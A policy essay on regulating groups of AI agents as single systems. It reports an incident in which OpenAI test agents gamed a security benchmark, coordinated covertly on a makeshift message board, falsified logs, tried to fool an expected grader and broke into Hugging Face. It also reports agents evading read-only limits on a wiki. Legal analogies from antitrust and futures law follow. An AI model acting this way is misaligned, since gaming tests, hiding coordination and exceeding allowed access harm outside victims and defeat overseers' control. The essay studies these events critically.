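# When Interacting AI Agents Should Be Regulated as a Single System

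## What it means to regulate many agents as one system

An AI agent is an AI model set up to pursue a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. It might search the web, edit files, run code or pay an invoice, then check the result and continue. Companies now run agents in groups, and agents from different companies interact. Most AI laws still attach duties to one thing at a time. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the EU AI Act as a law about discrete models and systems. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) prefer that laws on the most advanced AI cover large developers rather than particular models or uses.

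A regulated unit is the thing to which a legal duty, limit or penalty applies. It can be a model, a system, a firm or, in principle, a group of agents. Single-system treatment means making a group of agents one regulated unit for at least one legal purpose, but not necessarily for all. For example, it can make sense to treat a group as one unit when a regulator tests it and as many units when a court assigns liability.

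### Agents, instances and orchestrators

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses an invented case to show how quickly it becomes hard to count AI actors. In 2030, a householder lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a rival company's model and sends a cluster of small open-source agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI comes to the house because the home network has been piggybacking on a defence contractor's. By then the small agents no longer exist. The case might involve one AI actor, eighteen, or several dozen.

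Each of those copies is an instance, or one running copy of a model. A thousand agents may be a thousand instances of one model. But "running copy" is itself ambiguous. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on how to individuate language models, distinguishes the hardware that runs a model from the model as it runs on a single conversation. One conversation can move between machines, so counting machines gives the wrong number. It can also pass from one model to another, as when a service routes a hard question to a slower reasoning model. Regulators don't have to decide which of these is the real individual, but they do have to define "agent" if they set a limit "per agent", and firms will prefer the definition that suits them.

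A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to work together. Often an orchestrator, which can be an agent or an ordinary program, assigns the work. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, lists the common layouts in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026): agents working in sequence, agents under a supervisor, and a "swarm" of agents working at the same time and handing tasks to one another.

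Tian, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *An Outlook on the Opportunities and Challenges of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, give a formal version. At each time step, agent *i* receives an input $x$, made up of the latest outputs of the agents it observes plus any feedback from outside. It then draws a new internal state $s'$ and an output $y$ at random from its own probability distribution $P_i$, which depends on its previous state $s$ and on that input:

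$$(s', y) \sim P_i(\,\cdot \mid s, x)$$

The system consists of the agents, a directed graph showing which agents observe which others, and a rule for changing that graph. In a flight-booking example, one agent turns a customer's request into a query, another finds flights, another takes payment, and a fourth joins only when needed to offer promotions. The definition doesn't include ownership, so the mathematics would be the same whether the four agents belonged to one airline or to four companies, although their legal treatment would differ.

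### Headcount and power

A system with more agents is not necessarily more powerful. A single model running in a loop can wipe out a company's customer records if it has permission to write to the live database, while fifty models that only pass messages to each other cannot change anything outside the group. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) surveyed eleven official and industry descriptions of "agentic" AI and found that the European Data Protection Supervisor and a European Commission report both reserve the word for several agents under an orchestrator. That restriction is a mistake if it is meant to track power, which depends more on what IMDA calls an agent's "action-space", the range of actions its tools and permissions allow. Action-space is also separate from how far the agent chooses its own steps.

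Osmond and Jego go slightly too far, though, when they say that the capacity for harm does not depend on how many models take part. Agents can combine their permissions. If one agent can read the payroll but cannot send anything, and another can send email but cannot read the payroll, an orchestrator that can call both can leak the payroll. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA tells companies to use several narrow agents instead of a single "all-powerful" one. That is a sensible precaution against accidents, but an inspector who checks each agent alone will miss what they can do together. A thousand agents with the same modest permission can also get through far more targets in a day than one can.

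### Five legal effects

Treating a group as one system can mean any of five things, and lawmakers can choose among them.

The simplest way to regulate many agents as one system is to count them together against a threshold. Many rules apply only above a certain amount of something, such as computing power or money. An aggregation rule adds up the amounts from several separate things and treats the total as if it belonged to one. With agents, the regulator adds up what all the members do and compares the total with the limit, without having to work out which agent did what.

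A single safety assessment of the group is more demanding, because testers examine the agents connected as they will be in use. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the basic reason for testing them together: failures in such systems cannot be broken down into failures of individual agents. A tester can try agent *i* on every input they think of, but in the group its inputs come from other agents, and some of those will be inputs nobody anticipated.

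Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, used in combination, produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, against under 3% for either model alone. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* cites this result and attributes the failure solely to interaction. But in the original paper, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, an adversary splits the task and gives each part to the model that will do it. The result is therefore good evidence that testing models one at a time misses the risk of someone deliberately combining them, but weaker evidence about agents that go wrong together without anyone directing them.

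European regulators have already moved towards joint assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a combined configuration as one AI system, though the law firm Arthur Cox notes that this applies only "for classification purposes".

Treating a group of agents as a single system can also mean holding one person or firm answerable for what the group did, even when nobody can say which member did it. Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin" identity for the link between an AI's action and a responsible human. Lending law shows how this can work without a new theory of agents. As *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) explains, legal risk under US fair-lending rules can depend on the whole institution's pattern of outcomes. A bank may have one agent for marketing, one for credit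 scores and one for interest rates, each of which passes its own check. If the loans are still skewed against a protected group, the bank faces legal risk, and the three passed checks do not excuse it.

Regulating interacting agents as one system would also mean requiring a single incident report. Under the EU AI Act, Nugteren observes, each provider reports what its own logs show. Providers of general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office and providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, so when their products interact and cause harm, no authority receives a full account. Working out what happened is hard even with all the records in one place. In 2025 tests that Nugteren cites, the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a failure 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but that does not help much when another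 company holds half the logs.

The last effect is that a single order could stop the whole group. Shutting down one agent is useless if an orchestrator starts a replacement a second later. A group order would cover every instance, the orchestrator, and the passwords and keys they use, but it would also halt agents that are doing nothing wrong.

Some of these effects can apply without the others. Suppose an insurer's claims agent and a garage chain's booking agent fall into a loop in which each keeps cancelling the other's work, and 3,000 drivers wait a month for their cars. A single incident report makes sense because neither company's log shows the loop. It also makes sense to test the agents together before the companies reconnect them. But it doesn't make sense to hold one party answerable for both agents, since the firms have separate customers and contracts. To stop the harm, a regulator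 only has to close the connection between the two agents, and each can go on serving everyone else.

None of the five requires the group to become a legal person, meaning an entity that can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Food regulators recall whole batches of spinach, for example, though a batch is not a legal person. The count only takes arithmetic, the assessment is a test, and the report is a document. A stop order goes to whoever can carry it out, and the answerable party can be an existing person or company.

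Arbel and colleagues do propose a new legal person, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. They think owners will often be unable to foresee or monitor what their agents do, a concern separate from the five effects, and they want penalties that change the agents' own behaviour by taking away money and computing power. To target these penalties, a court would need what they call "thick" identity, a way of sorting AIs into units that share goals. They may be right about how little owners can monitor, but a regulator can add up, test, report on or shut down a group of agents without settling that question, and even an A-corp must have identifiable human owners.

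### Control, coordination and scale

Whether to regulate agents as a single system depends on who controls them, whether they adjust to each other, and how large they are in total.

Common control exists when one person or firm owns, can direct, or can stop all the agents. The agents need not interact. For example, a firm that runs a coding agent and a travel-booking agent controls both, even if neither affects the other.

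Agents coordinate when they adjust to one another so that their joint conduct differs from what they would do separately. A rough test is whether an agent would act the same way without the others. Agents can coordinate without a shared owner or an agreement. IMDA gives the example of pricing agents at different organisations that observe each other's prices and settle on higher ones without any instruction to collude. Coordinating agents also need not form a collective agent, which is a group whose joint behaviour is well predicted by treating it as one actor with goals of its own.

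Combined scale is the total computing power, capability or market weight of a group of agents, rather than of any one member. A million hobbyists' agents could together use an enormous amount of computing power even if they had no other connection to one another.

### Counting too narrowly

Suppose a law requires a licence for any agent that probes more than 500 outside computers a day for security holes. A firm without a licence wants to probe 400,000 in a day, so its orchestrator starts 1,000 agents and gives each 400 addresses. The agents send back their findings, and the orchestrator merges them into one ranked list of ways to break in. An inspector who checks each agent separately finds no violation, though together the agents probed 800 times the limit.

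This is an easy case because the agents pass all three tests: one firm controls them, the orchestrator fits their work together, and the licence was meant to address their combined scale. It is also a likely case, because splitting a system into many agents takes almost no effort. Arbel and colleagues estimate that starting a new instance is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a fake company. A per-agent limit therefore restricts only firms that don't try to get around it.

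They illustrate the mistake with twins, Anna and Betty, who are each content as long as either of them gets what she wants. Punishing Anna for Betty's misdeeds changes nothing, because Anna will happily confess to all of them. Only a penalty on both twins will deter either of them.

Applying the limit to each firm works for counting agents, and it is simpler than defining a group of agents. But it does not specify what a tester should examine, because a firm cannot be run in a laboratory. The tester needs the orchestrator connected to its 1,000 agents. A limit per firm also fails when the work is spread over ten allied companies, and the case for counting their agents together then has to rest on coordination.

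### Counting too widely

Suppose 1,000 unrelated shops each rent a shopping assistant built on the same model. The assistants answer customers and reorder stock. They write in the same style and make the same mistakes, and on the first cold morning of October, the assistants at all the shops that sell gloves order more. A regulator notices the resemblance, adds up the shops' sales and concludes that a single seller holds a large share of the market. When one florist's assistant leaks customers' addresses, the regulator fines all 1,000 shops and shuts down every assistant.

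This group has only combined scale, which is just the sum of its members. No shop can direct another shop's assistant. In Tian and colleagues' terms, the graph has no arrows between the assistants, so they are not a multi-agent system. If 999 of them were removed, the last would still order gloves. The assistants behave alike because each responds separately to a common cause, like people on a street opening their umbrellas when it rains.

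Splitting the penalty among all 1,000 owners is unfair to the 999 who could not have prevented what happened. It also gives the careless florist little reason to take more care, because the florist bears only a thousandth of the penalty. Arbel and colleagues make a similar point with a version of the twins example, in which Betty cares nothing for Anna and Anna always takes the blame, so Betty carries on as before.

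The software industry group BSA has complained to the European Commission that, under the draft guidelines, a component that would be exempt from the high-risk rules by itself can lose the exemption inside a complex system. The objection has some merit for a component that only reformats dates, but much less for one that shapes the final decision.

The case is different if the leak comes from a flaw in the shared model, so that anyone can get the addresses out of any of the 1,000 assistants by typing the same sentence. One incident report and one stop order would then be reasonable, even though the shops would still be 1,000 separate sellers. The order would go to the model's developer, who can withdraw or repair the model everywhere.

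## One owner and unplanned coordination: the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents taking part in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not asked them to do this and had intended to keep them isolated from one another. Because OpenAI owned all the agents, they clearly meet the test of common control, but it is still hard to say which agents made up the group.

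Most of the public evidence comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

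### From an impossible task to a break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives an agent a piece of software with a specified flaw. To pass, the agent must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string of characters, the "flag". From 7 July, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be beaten in the intended way. ExploitGym's developers had not meant to set impossible tasks, but an agent with days to spend on one will start looking for another way to pass.

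The agents ran in separate workspaces, but they all fetched software from the same internal store, which let users see each other's activity. On the night of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where others could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files.

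Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected a grader to check the logs of what they did and fail any agent that had got the flag by the wrong method. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the computed flag. Most of what the agents did over the next four days, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to fool the grader they expected.

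The agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to find records there that would show how the grader worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read private files. When a second agent confirmed the method, hundreds stopped their other work and joined in. Of the 533 agents active on the board in this period, over 90% took part, and by the afternoon about 60% of the board's traffic concerned the attack. Hugging Face shut the last of them out on 13 July, which KQED reports was days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

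### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. It called itself PHASEONE[big], where the brackets mark a redaction by OpenAI. The founder handed over its notes, and PHASEONE[big] began organising other agents, reasoning that it should "not own everything" itself. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others. When Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to just under a half.

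PHASEONE[big] had a lot of influence, but nine in ten assignments came from elsewhere. The main coordinators of the Hugging Face attack were other agents, which sorted the attackers into "lanes". Most attackers seem to have joined voluntarily, without needing orders from a leader. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in information about the grader, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. That gap is wide, although an AI model produced the counts and the investigators had no time to check them closely.

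The agents also developed rules for shared work, using words such as "hold", "veto", "owner" and "stop" to avoid spoiling each other's efforts. In one case, a file that only one agent was supposed to change disappeared, and its owner did not answer. Another agent looked up how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. The owner later came back and thanked the agent that had replaced it. The rules did not always work so well. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes of a riskier plan, heard nothing and went ahead. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 had done so by the end of 13 July.

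Some agents put their own tasks at risk for the group. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that were likely to end their runs. One recruit could go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". When another tried to delay its experiment by two hours, a recruiter pressed it to keep its promise because the result would save hundreds of others.

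Many of the recruits had already seen the computed flag and expected to fail anyway, which weakens this as evidence of self-sacrifice. One of them reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Other agents provided stronger evidence by leaving scripts behind to report to the board how grading worked. Grading began only after an agent had finished, so these agents could gain nothing from their scripts.

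A few agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, and the agent that had proposed the email complied. The agent that vetoed the plan had itself found the stolen credentials and the first way into Hugging Face. No agent alerted a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it.

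### Control, coordination and scale in the attack

OpenAI launched and owned the agents and could have shut them all down, which is enough for common control, even though it did not know that it needed to stop them. Under a legal test based on the power to stop agents, a company is therefore in control even when nobody there is watching them. That seems right, since otherwise a firm could escape responsibility by not monitoring its agents.

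The evidence for coordination is strong, but it lacks a proper comparison group. The investigators judged that the agents using the board reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. But they studied only agents that had used the board. Transcripts from the many thousands of agents in the same test that never used it would have shown how agents given the same impossible tasks behave alone.

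Some of the similarity among board members clearly came from their shared situation. For example, at least two message boards started separately within hours of each other, and two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. But shared circumstances cannot explain what happened on 11 July, when the proportion of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% soon after one agent posted that the way in worked.

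OpenAI did not plan for these agents to form a group, but it may have trained the habit that led them to do so. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. The investigators could not pursue this because it was outside the scope of their investigation.

The break-in depended less on the agents' combined scale than the figure of 700 suggests. Wijk and colleagues list milestones that a lone agent could not have reached, but these concern fooling the grader, not getting into Hugging Face. One agent found both the credentials and the first opening there. It had a reason to look, because the founder had asked on the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. With so many agents running, its discovery then led to hundreds of simultaneous intrusions. A safety test of a single agent might have revealed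 the skill, but not how fast the others would copy it.

### Which agents belonged to the group?

There are three obvious candidates for the single system: the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, the roughly 1,200 that used the board, and the roughly 700 attackers. The number of board users depends on the method of counting. OpenAI searched its transcripts for the board's address and found 1,196 that contained it. This search would miss any agent that communicated only by other routes, although the investigators think those routes carried a small minority of the traffic.

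Grouping the agents by model does not help. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an experimental model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model", and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. A law that treated all instances of a model as one unit would split the attackers into two units, one of which would also include every copy of Sol that had no part in the attack.

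A list of members would not have stayed accurate for long either, because the board outlasted most of its members. New batches of agents arrived on 10 and 11 July. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, probably because some outside process killed them. After 13 July, a later set of agents found the board and began signing messages too.

A safety assessment should have covered the largest group and the software store that connected it. Before 8 July there were no board users or attackers to examine in this test. There had been a warning, though, because earlier agents had used the same store in June to leave each other messages, and heavy agent traffic had caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI paused several evaluations, moved to a fresh copy of the store on 6 July, and approved a restart the next day. The move erased the old messages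 but left agents able to write new ones, and some of the new agents were communicating within about 20 hours of the first runs.

The assessment would also have needed many agents. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, then no more than about 6% of the agents ever used the board. A trial with 20 agents would have included about one such agent on average, and it would have had no other agent to write to. This is a problem for regulators who hope to test groups at low cost. Inspecting the connections between agents would cost less, because testing whether one agent could leave a message for another would have required only two agents.

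The 1,200 agents on the board are a better choice for an incident report. The attack depended on work that began before any agent had entered Hugging Face, including the founder's request for credentials and the takeover of an outside computer on 9 July, which agents used to reach the internet. A report limited to what the 700 did inside Hugging Face would leave out how they got in. Including all the agents would mostly add runs that never used the board.

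A stop order should have gone wider still, to every agent that could reach the store. Stopping only the attackers would have left about 500 board users with the group's notes and stolen credentials, and new agents were joining the attack almost as soon as they found the board. The sudden stop on 12 July gives some idea of what a partial shutdown achieves. It removed the main coordinators of the attack and activity fell sharply, though the agents had also been finding little of use at Hugging Face. Some of the remaining agents were still trying their credentials when Hugging Face revoked them. An order would therefore also have had to cover the board, the credentials, and any outside machines the agents had taken over.

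Such a broad order would have been easy to justify here, because these agents were running tests and had no customers, so OpenAI would have lost some research time. There would have been no reason to shut down the public's copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no known connection to the board.

### What six days could establish

Wijk and colleagues had first planned a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice when they raised problems with the data. The later visits expanded their set of transcripts from about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion, to about 1,300. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

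The investigators' numbers are more reliable than their account of motives. They looked for the transcripts behind 100 randomly chosen messages and concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. But the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made the log differ from what it actually did. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but a subtle one would be harder to find.

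OpenAI also chose the period of the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any information that was not already public. The parties agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI requested. The questions did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The investigators also could not run the experimental model that most of the agents in the group ran on.

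Critics replied that an investigation isn't independent if the company can edit the findings and decide whether to invite the investigators again. Some called for compulsory inquiries like those that follow plane crashes. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. This influence is a good reason to want an investigator with legal powers, even if everything they published is accurate.

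The choice of dates matters most for deciding what to regulate as one system, because by choosing them OpenAI decided which agents counted as part of the incident. OpenAI had said publicly that agents were using unsanctioned message boards during training as early as May, and that its own infrastructure remained compromised after 13 July. The investigation covered neither. A company that must report on a group of agents has an interest in defining the group narrowly, so the regulator should set the boundary, or at least be able to widen it.

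### Another group on a German wiki

On 4 September 2026, nine days after METR and Redwood published, Sydney Von Arx and three co-authors reported on another set of agents in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They had found about 18,000 posts on a little-used German-language wiki, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had been answering timed series of questions by looking things up online. OpenAI apparently meant to let them read the internet but not write to it, and the agents got around the restriction.

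The agents first managed to post on 24 May, and initially left lists of useful links. From 16 June they wrote to each other directly, pooled answers and shared ways around their restrictions. One agent noticed that the site's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it made a backup page with a name starting with ZZZ. The posts stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a few on 1 and 2 July. Visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI had begun on 21 June, so Von Arx and her co-authors think the company found the wiki and stepped in. The timing makes that a reasonable inference, but the researchers could see only public posts and visitor records, not the agents' reasoning or OpenAI's internal decisions.

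They also think this group was separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face. If so, a rule based on common control would treat the two groups as one system because they had the same owner, but a rule based on coordination would not, unless someone finds messages passing between them.

Coordination is the better guide to which agents a stop order should cover, since shutting down the wiki agents in June would not have affected the ExploitGym agents, which had not yet started. Common control is the better guide for reporting, because anyone responsible for the July tests needed to know what the wiki had shown, whether or not the same agents were involved: OpenAI's test agents would look for somewhere to leave messages and use it to cheat. collusion.wiki notes that neither OpenAI's report of 26 August nor METR's explicitly mentions the wiki.

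### California's suit

On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two existing laws: the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers harm to rights that the whole community shares.

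The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigation. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents but had made 27 public.

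OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also said the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A shared problem is a weak defence to the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own controls, though it may bear on whether its precautions were reasonable.

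The suit does not depend on treating the agents as a single system, because the wrongs it alleges are OpenAI's own, in how it ran its tests, how it monitored them and what it told the public. One escaped agent could support the same kinds of claim as 700. The complaint mentions "hundreds of individual autonomous AI agents", but it also refers to "OpenAI's attack". *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta rejects the idea of passing "the blame to machines".

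Other public accounts differ on how many agents there were, though this doesn't change who is accountable for the break-in. Boone writes of a single "AI agent". The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that attributes the break-in to one experimental model.

The number of attackers could affect the penalty, however. Xinhua reports that California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. With two defendants, the total would be $5,000 if the whole attack is one violation and $3.5 million if each of the 700 attackers counts as one. The complaint also alleges roughly 17,600 hostile actions, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), and the total would be about $88 million if each action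 is a violation.

A court might well count something other than agents, such as misleading statements or the people they reached, because the alleged violations are the company's. But if it counted agents, treating the group as a single system would help OpenAI. Bonta already grouped the agents in one respect when he described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents".

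## Ownership and control as the test: Copperweld, American Needle and futures position limits

OpenAI owned every agent that attacked Hugging Face, so common control was easy to establish. It is harder when agents belong to a parent company and its subsidiary, or to rival firms that rent the same model. US law has faced the same difficulty for decades. Antitrust courts decide when two companies count as one, and a futures regulation sets out when several trading accounts count as one trader's.

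### A parent and its subsidiary

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. A violation requires at least two actors. A firm acting alone falls under Section 2, which applies only if the firm monopolises a market or threatens to. Conduct that is illegal for two actors can therefore be legal for one.

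The Supreme Court's decision in *Copperweld Corp. et al. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984) depended on this count. In 1972 Copperweld bought a steel-tubing business, Regal, and put it into a wholly owned subsidiary. A former Regal manager then founded a competitor, Independence Tube, and ordered a tubing mill from a company called Yoder. Copperweld sent Yoder a warning letter, Yoder backed out two days later, and Independence opened nine months late. A jury cleared Yoder of conspiracy but found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired with each other. The trial court tripled the antitrust damages to about $7.5 million.

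The justices reversed the verdict five to three. Chief Justice Burger wrote that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary have "a complete unity of interest", and compared them to a team of horses with a single driver. How much freedom Copperweld gave Regal did not matter, because a parent "may assert full control at any moment". Burger added that Regal had done the same work as an ordinary division of its previous owner, and a company cannot conspire with its own division. If separate incorporation made the difference, companies would turn their subsidiaries into divisions, as the distiller Seagram did after it lost a case in 1951.

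Justice Stevens argued in dissent that Copperweld and Regal had tried to keep a competitor out of the market, which had little to do with running a company efficiently, and that courts could keep judging whether each restraint was reasonable. The majority admitted that its reading left a "gap", since one large firm can restrain trade as much as two smaller firms acting together. It accepted the gap because courts would otherwise have to review every decision a firm makes. It also noted that merger control, Section 2 and other laws still applied, and that Independence's complaint was a matter for state tort law. Similarly, treating several AI agents as one actor is safe only if some other rule covers what that actor does.

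### Thirty-two football teams

The National Football League (NFL) has 32 separately owned teams. In 1963 the teams formed a company, NFL Properties, to license their names and logos. In 2000 they voted to let it grant exclusive licences, and it gave Reebok a ten-year exclusive right to make the teams' hats. American Needle, a hat maker, lost its licence as a result and sued. Two lower courts found that the teams were a single entity when they licensed their logos.

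In *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the view that the league's teams were a single firm when they licensed their logos together. Justice Stevens, who had dissented in *Copperweld*, wrote the opinion. He explained that the legal question is whether an agreement joins "separate economic actors pursuing separate economic interests" and so deprives the market of independent centres of decision-making. Because the question is about how the parties operate, neither their legal form nor the fact that they "seem" like one firm settles it. The New Orleans Saints and the Indianapolis Colts, for example, each owned a logo that a hat maker might want, and without their agreement each could have sold its own licence. The same was true of all 32 teams, so each was a separate centre of decision-making.

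The NFL borrowed Burger's image and argued that NFL Properties was the teams' single driver. Stevens replied that cartel members also have common interests, at the expense of everyone else. He added that a cartel generally works better when it is run through a joint company, because its members find it harder to cheat. The fact that football requires cooperation did not help the NFL either, since nut makers and bolt makers can conspire even though a nut is useless without a bolt. The need to cooperate may make an agreement reasonable, and the Court sent the case back for a lower court to consider that.

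Regal and NFL Properties each had their own management, but their owners could overrule them. Copperweld owned Regal, whereas NFL Properties belonged to the teams, which had interests of their own. A regulator looking at an agent that works for several firms should therefore find out who can overrule whom and who keeps the profits.

### Partial ownership

Copperweld covers only wholly owned subsidiaries, and the Court expressly left the rest undecided. *Partial Ownership of Subsidiaries, Unity of Purpose, and Antitrust Liability*, a University of Chicago student's comment, describes the law on partly owned subsidiaries as unclear. Soon after Copperweld, one federal court held that a parent could not conspire with a 51%-owned subsidiary, while another required ownership of very nearly 100%. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *Antitrust Byte*, courts now tend to weigh evidence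 of both common control and common purpose, and a majority stake is not necessarily enough.

A 2002 thesis, *The Intra-Enterprise Conspiracy Doctrine*, proposes a more predictable test based on whether the parent can control the subsidiary. Courts would presume control if the parent owned a majority of the shares, but the other side could try to prove otherwise. Some courts relied on purpose instead. Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *The Majority-Owned Venture* describes how the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, looked for "unity of purpose or a common design" regardless of how the companies were structured. After American Needle, a common purpose looks like weak evidence by itself, because the members of any cartel share one too.

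Even complete ownership protects only dealings inside the group. In a 2018 case that the law firm Severson & Werson summarises, the Ninth Circuit refused immunity to a parent and subsidiary accused of conspiring with unrelated companies. Similarly, one firm's agents could be treated as a single actor when they deal with each other, but as one of several parties when they coordinate with another firm's agents.

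### Who wants to be one actor?

Under Section 1, companies benefit from being treated as one actor, which is why the NFL claimed to be one. Treating AI agents as a single system would usually add duties, such as a joint safety test or a combined count against a limit, so companies would benefit from claiming that their agents are separate. A corporate group might tell an antitrust court that its two subsidiaries are a single enterprise and tell an AI regulator that the subsidiaries' agents are unrelated.

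Both claims could be correct, because the two laws have different purposes. But the claims rest on some of the same facts, such as whether the parent can override the subsidiaries, and a company should give the same account of those facts to an antitrust court and an AI regulator. The regulator should be able to use what the company has told the court as evidence.

The reversal also changes which mistakes do the most harm. If an antitrust court wrongly treats two companies as one, an agreement between rivals escapes Section 1, so it makes sense to demand strong proof of unity. If an AI regulator wrongly treats two groups of agents as one, the usual result is an unnecessary test or an inflated count. If it wrongly treats them as separate, any firm can avoid a limit by splitting up its agents. For counting, at least, the regulator should therefore add agents together on fairly weak evidence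 and let the firm prove that they are independent. An order to shut down every agent in a group needs stronger evidence because it can do much more damage to people who did nothing wrong.

### How the futures rule adds up accounts

Futures regulation already works roughly this way. A futures contract commits someone to buy or sell a commodity, such as wheat, at a set price on a later date. Congress has directed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to limit speculative positions where necessary to prevent the harm excessive speculation can cause. The limits would not work if traders could get around them by opening new accounts.

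According to eCFR's *Limits on Positions*, as of 6 August 2026, the aggregation rule (17 CFR 150.4) requires a trader to count in full every account whose trading it controls, directly or indirectly, and every account in which it has an ownership interest of 10% or more. People who act under an express or implied agreement or understanding count as one person.

Suppose the limit is 5,000 wheat contracts and an invented firm, Marlow, has the following connections. All the accounts hold positions that gain if the price rises.

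| Account | Contracts held | Marlow's connection | Contracts counted |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Marlow's own account | 2,400 | Owns it | 2,400 |
| Dunmore Grain | 1,500 | Owns 12% | 1,500 |
| A client's account | 900 | Chooses the trades, owns nothing | 900 |
| Ashby Partners | 600 | Has agreed to buy together | 600 |
| Fenwick Fund | 2,000 | Owns 8%, has no say in trading | 0 |
| **Total** | **7,400** | | **5,400** |

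Marlow is 400 contracts over the limit, though its own account holds less than half the limit. Its 12% share of Dunmore's 1,500 contracts amounts to only 180, but all 1,500 count toward Marlow's total. None would count if its stake were 9%. A sharp threshold like this is easy to apply, but investors can also see exactly how large a stake they can buy without having the other firm's contracts counted as their own.

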